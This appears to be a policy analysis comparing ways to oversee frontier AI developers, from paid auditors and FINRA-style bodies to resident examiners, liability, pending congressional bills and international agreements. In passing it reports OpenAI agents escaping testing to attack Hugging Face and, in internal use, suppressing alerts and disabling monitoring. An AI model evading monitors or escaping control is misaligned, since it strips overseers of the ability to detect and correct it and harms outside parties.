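An experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, shows how much auditors' pay arrangements matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

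An AI law could copy this fairly easily by having developers pay into a fund and officials choose the auditor by lot. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second team needs the same access and expertise as the first, and a safety test is much harder to interpret than a pollution reading. An auditor working only from the developer's own framework can confirm that the company kept its promises without learning whether they were good enough.

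Some people would therefore skip private auditors. In a June 2026 review of a blueprint for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors, since there are only about five frontier developers. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Clearances matter most for tests of weapons knowledge, where the right answers may be secret.

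### Private regulators in competition

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a regulatory market for AI. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators write the detailed rules and compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

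A private regulator would help with speed and expertise, since it could rewrite its rules in a week and hire whomever it liked. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, said he wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes".

Judging private regulators by outcomes is difficult for AI, however. A government can compare regulators of cars or food by counting crashes or cases of food poisoning. Catastrophes from AI are rare, so a regulator whose clients have gone five years without one may be excellent or merely lucky. If the government can't tell the difference, developers will prefer whichever regulator is quickest and cheapest. To prevent this, officials would have to judge the private regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

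*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by Dean Ball, proposes a voluntary system. Government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer that met one body's standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, similarly offered certified developers a defence against some claims for injury or damage.

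Whether developers join a voluntary scheme depends on how much they fear lawsuits. If certification costs $30 million a year and a developer expects misuse claims to cost $20 million, it will stay out. A careless developer might expect more claims, but it would also pay more to reach the standard. Ball's bargain usefully protects a developer only when a customer misuses a model. OpenAI could not have used it to escape a claim over Hugging Face, since no customer was involved.

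Ball proposes this instead of a central regulator. He argues that a traditional agency would adapt too slowly to such a fast-changing technology, and that a single regulator would apply its mistakes to every developer at once, while competing bodies could try different methods. He adds that nobody should necessarily have complete control over something as powerful as AI. The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 gives this worry some support, because one cabinet secretary shut down a product worldwide with a letter.

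But competition shows which method works only if someone can observe the results, and the government would still have to decide which private bodies to authorise. Ball made his argument before he joined OpenAI, which would be one of the regulated firms, and it should be judged on its merits.

### The stockbrokers' model

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a single industry-funded body instead of several competing ones. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Mark Thomas had suggested something similar in April, and by late July the White House was reviewing a plan that the Treasury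 secretary had helped develop, as Lawfare reports.

The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by American brokerage firms. Nearly every broker that deals with the public has to belong to it. It writes rules, examines its members and can fine them or expel them from the business. As a private body, it can pay more and hire faster than a government department.

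FINRA is also overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve most of its rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish it for failing to enforce the law. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such a body and oversee it. The White House plan would therefore have put the AI body under the SEC too. That solves the legal problem, but the SEC's staff specialize in financial markets and company accounts, and they would have to learn enough about frontier models to notice when the AI body was being lenient. CAISI has more expertise in models but no power to supervise anyone.

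A coordinated slowdown would be especially hard to arrange without a supervisor, because competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were exempt from antitrust law, largely because the SEC had the power to review them. An AI body might need similar government control, or an exemption from Congress, before its members could agree to a delay without that legal risk.

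The number of members matters as well. FINRA has more than 3,000, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget. If five AI developers funded a similar body equally, each would provide 20% of its income. Unless membership was compulsory, a developer could respond to an unwelcome decision by leaving and withdrawing its funding.

### Examiners inside the company

Banking offers a different model. At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site all year. They read internal reports, question managers and follow problems over time, instead of waiting for the bank's filings.

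Resident examiners suit frontier AI in one important respect. A pre-release test examines a model at one moment, but Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and much of the danger may arise before any release. OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May and June 2026 but did not grasp how serious they were. A resident examiner might have pressed them to stop the tests. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An examiner who waited for the next model's release would have learned of this late or not at all.

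Independent oversight from inside AI companies has support in Congress and the industry. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for truly independent monitors inside every frontier company. Dario Amodei's outline for a law, published on 30 November, includes independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

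Ten examiners in each of five companies would cost a modest $25 million a year, at $500,000 a person including overheads. That is two and a half times CAISI's present budget, but about what the industry spent on the Alex Bores primary.

Supervisors do not always act on the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had seen the weaknesses but had not done enough to get the bank to fix them. Examiners who spend years in one company may also come to think like its managers. Regulators can rotate them, but each new examiner then has to learn the company's systems. Bank supervision is mostly confidential, so outsiders rarely find out that examiners have been too lenient until a bank fails.

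Koonin objected that examiners would have less leverage over AI developers than over banks, because AI developers don't need a charter. Congress could require one. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters modelled on those of national banks, which AI companies would have to renew every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan does not yet define an AI company. The plan also calls for union recognition and the break-up of large technology groups, which would give the industry many more reasons to fight it.

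### What a court can do without a rulebook

A court can hold a developer responsible even if no technical standard for AI exists. In an ordinary negligence case, the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and experts for each side explain what that would have involved.

California tried this on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the first state lawsuit over the agents' cyberattacks. The state accuses OpenAI of violating California's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, claims that aren't specific to AI. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state counts at least 80 incidents. The state wants a judge to order safer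 testing and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices.

OpenAI replied that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California's suit against OpenAI avoids some of the obstacles that hold back regulators. The state does not need to show that OpenAI sold the model, so the research exemption that troubles the European Commission is not an issue. A judge can also order OpenAI to produce more documents, and punish a refusal, if the judge finds its response to the state's subpoenas inadequate. The state says that response consisted of blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

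California also had a strong financial reason to leave OpenAI alone. AI companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the industry helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attorney general sued anyway, which is some evidence against the view that governments can't afford to confront these companies.

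Courts are slow, though, and by the time one rules, every developer might have abandoned the methods at issue. A judge may also know less about AI than a regulator does. The verdict would depend on the facts of one company's conduct, leaving other companies to guess what they should do.

Damages have a deeper problem, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986: a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and lowers the chance of a disaster by $\Delta p$. If the disaster would do harm $H$, the precaution is worth taking when

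$$c < \Delta p \times H.$$

But a company with assets $A$, smaller than $H$, can lose only $A$. If it cares only about money, it takes the precaution when

$$c < \Delta p \times A.$$

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, and a $20 billion safety programme would cut the chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The programme would save the public $50 billion on average, which is well above its cost. But the developer can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so it would save only $5 billion on average and would not fund the programme. A smaller developer would have even less reason to fund it. In the worst cases, there might be nobody left to sue, or no court to hear the claim.

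Compulsory insurance would make more money available for compensation, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion either. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested that courts add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company was running a much larger risk. The developer would then pay for part of that risk while it could still afford to. California is doing something similar in its suit, seeking changes after an attack that caused little lasting damage. Both approaches depend on a smaller incident happening first.

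### Three bills and the power to say no

Only approval before release would fully restore the FDA's advantage of being able to refuse when in doubt. Three proposals in Congress come close in different ways, though none has become law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table draws on Hashim and colleagues, and the emergency powers in the first column come from the July version of the bill, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

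| | FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No approval needed, and no binding federal safety standard | Developer must get approval | Model must meet government standards |
| Power to block | Emergency orders of up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Government can refuse approval | Commerce secretary can block release, with emergency powers almost at once |
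| Stronger state laws | Survive, since a revision in November | Survive | Survive |

The important difference is who bears the burden of proof. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model unless the Commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary has to justify the order if the company challenges it. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer has to wait for approval before releasing the model. Because a clean test result proves so little, the burden of proof could decide most of the difficult cases.

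The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a private verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a strange judgement to leave to a private firm because people disagree about it for reasons unrelated to engineering. The developer would also choose the verifier. A congressional watchdog would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. These reports would help Congress spot a lack of independence but would not correct it.

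The penalties are much more proportionate to the developers' size than California's are. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day.

The SAFE AI Act would have the government itself test models before internal use as well as before release. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which seems to describe the attack on Hugging Face. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Under a milder version in Amodei's outline, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

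Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it passed. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by roughly four to seven months in 2026. At that pace, a capability that was new when the president signed the bill would be available in open-weight models about a year before those rules took effect.

A bill's definitions can also exclude cases it is meant to cover. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

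A rule that requires approval works only as well as the agency's staffing allows. If one government team takes 30 days to examine each model, it can examine about 12 a year. Five developers that each released four models a year would need nearly two such teams. The statute determines what happens to the models that go unexamined. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the NSA review models but let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an underfunded agency would approve models by default. If the law instead made developers wait, the same shortage would delay harmless models, and companies would press Congress either to weaken the law or to fund more testers.

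The other main dispute has been over state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the bill's June predecessor was the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. On 19 November Trahan announced that stronger state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this as one of several setbacks for companies that want a single national standard. Keeping state laws means more paperwork for developers, but capturing one federal agency would then not be enough to escape regulation.

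Prospects for all three bills improved when the Democrats won Congress, which they take over in January 2027. The bills still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She said companies should be able to show they have done their homework before wide release (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

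### Agreements that inspectors can test

None of these laws would bind a foreign developer that did not sell to Americans. An agreement between governments could, if each could check that the others were complying. Checking is easiest when the rule concerns something outside the model.

Koonin's model is DNA screening, in which suppliers refuse orders for dangerous sequences. An inspector can check this by placing a disguised order and seeing if it arrives. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The result was alarming, but governments learned exactly which suppliers had failed and gained a test they could repeat.

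A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is far more important and much harder to check, because no state will let a rival inspect its command systems. Such a promise may still hold, since each side has its own reasons to keep it. Narrow agreements do not limit general capabilities, so they would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Rival governments would give up much less under them than under a limit on frontier development, because a state that screens DNA orders does not fall behind in AI.

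The table below sets each design against the five conditions.

| Design | Knowledge | Independence | Legal reach | Speed | Willing government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Better, but near misses may go unreported | Little change; companies write their own plans | Can cover internal use | Good; companies update their plans | Asks little; three states have laws |
| Outside auditors | Better if qualified auditors exist | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Same as the law that requires them | Good | Asks little |
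| Competing private regulators | Better at the firms; officials must still judge them | Risk that the most lenient wins business | Weak if voluntary | Very good | Asks for steady oversight |
| Industry body like FINRA | Good | Weak without a strong agency above it | Depends on compulsory membership | Good | Needs a new law or an SEC role |
| Resident examiners | Best of all | At risk from long contact | Covers work before release | Continuous | Needs access powers and a budget |
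| Liability | Courts can demand documents but lack expertise | Strong | Can cover unreleased models | No new rule needed, but cases take years | One attorney general can act |
| Approval before release | Agency can refuse when in doubt | A bigger prize for lobbyists | Depends on whether it covers internal use | Depends on staffing | Asks the most |
| Narrow international agreements | Good where inspectors can run a test | Less exposed to AI developers | Crosses borders | Slow to negotiate | Needs several governments, but at low cost |
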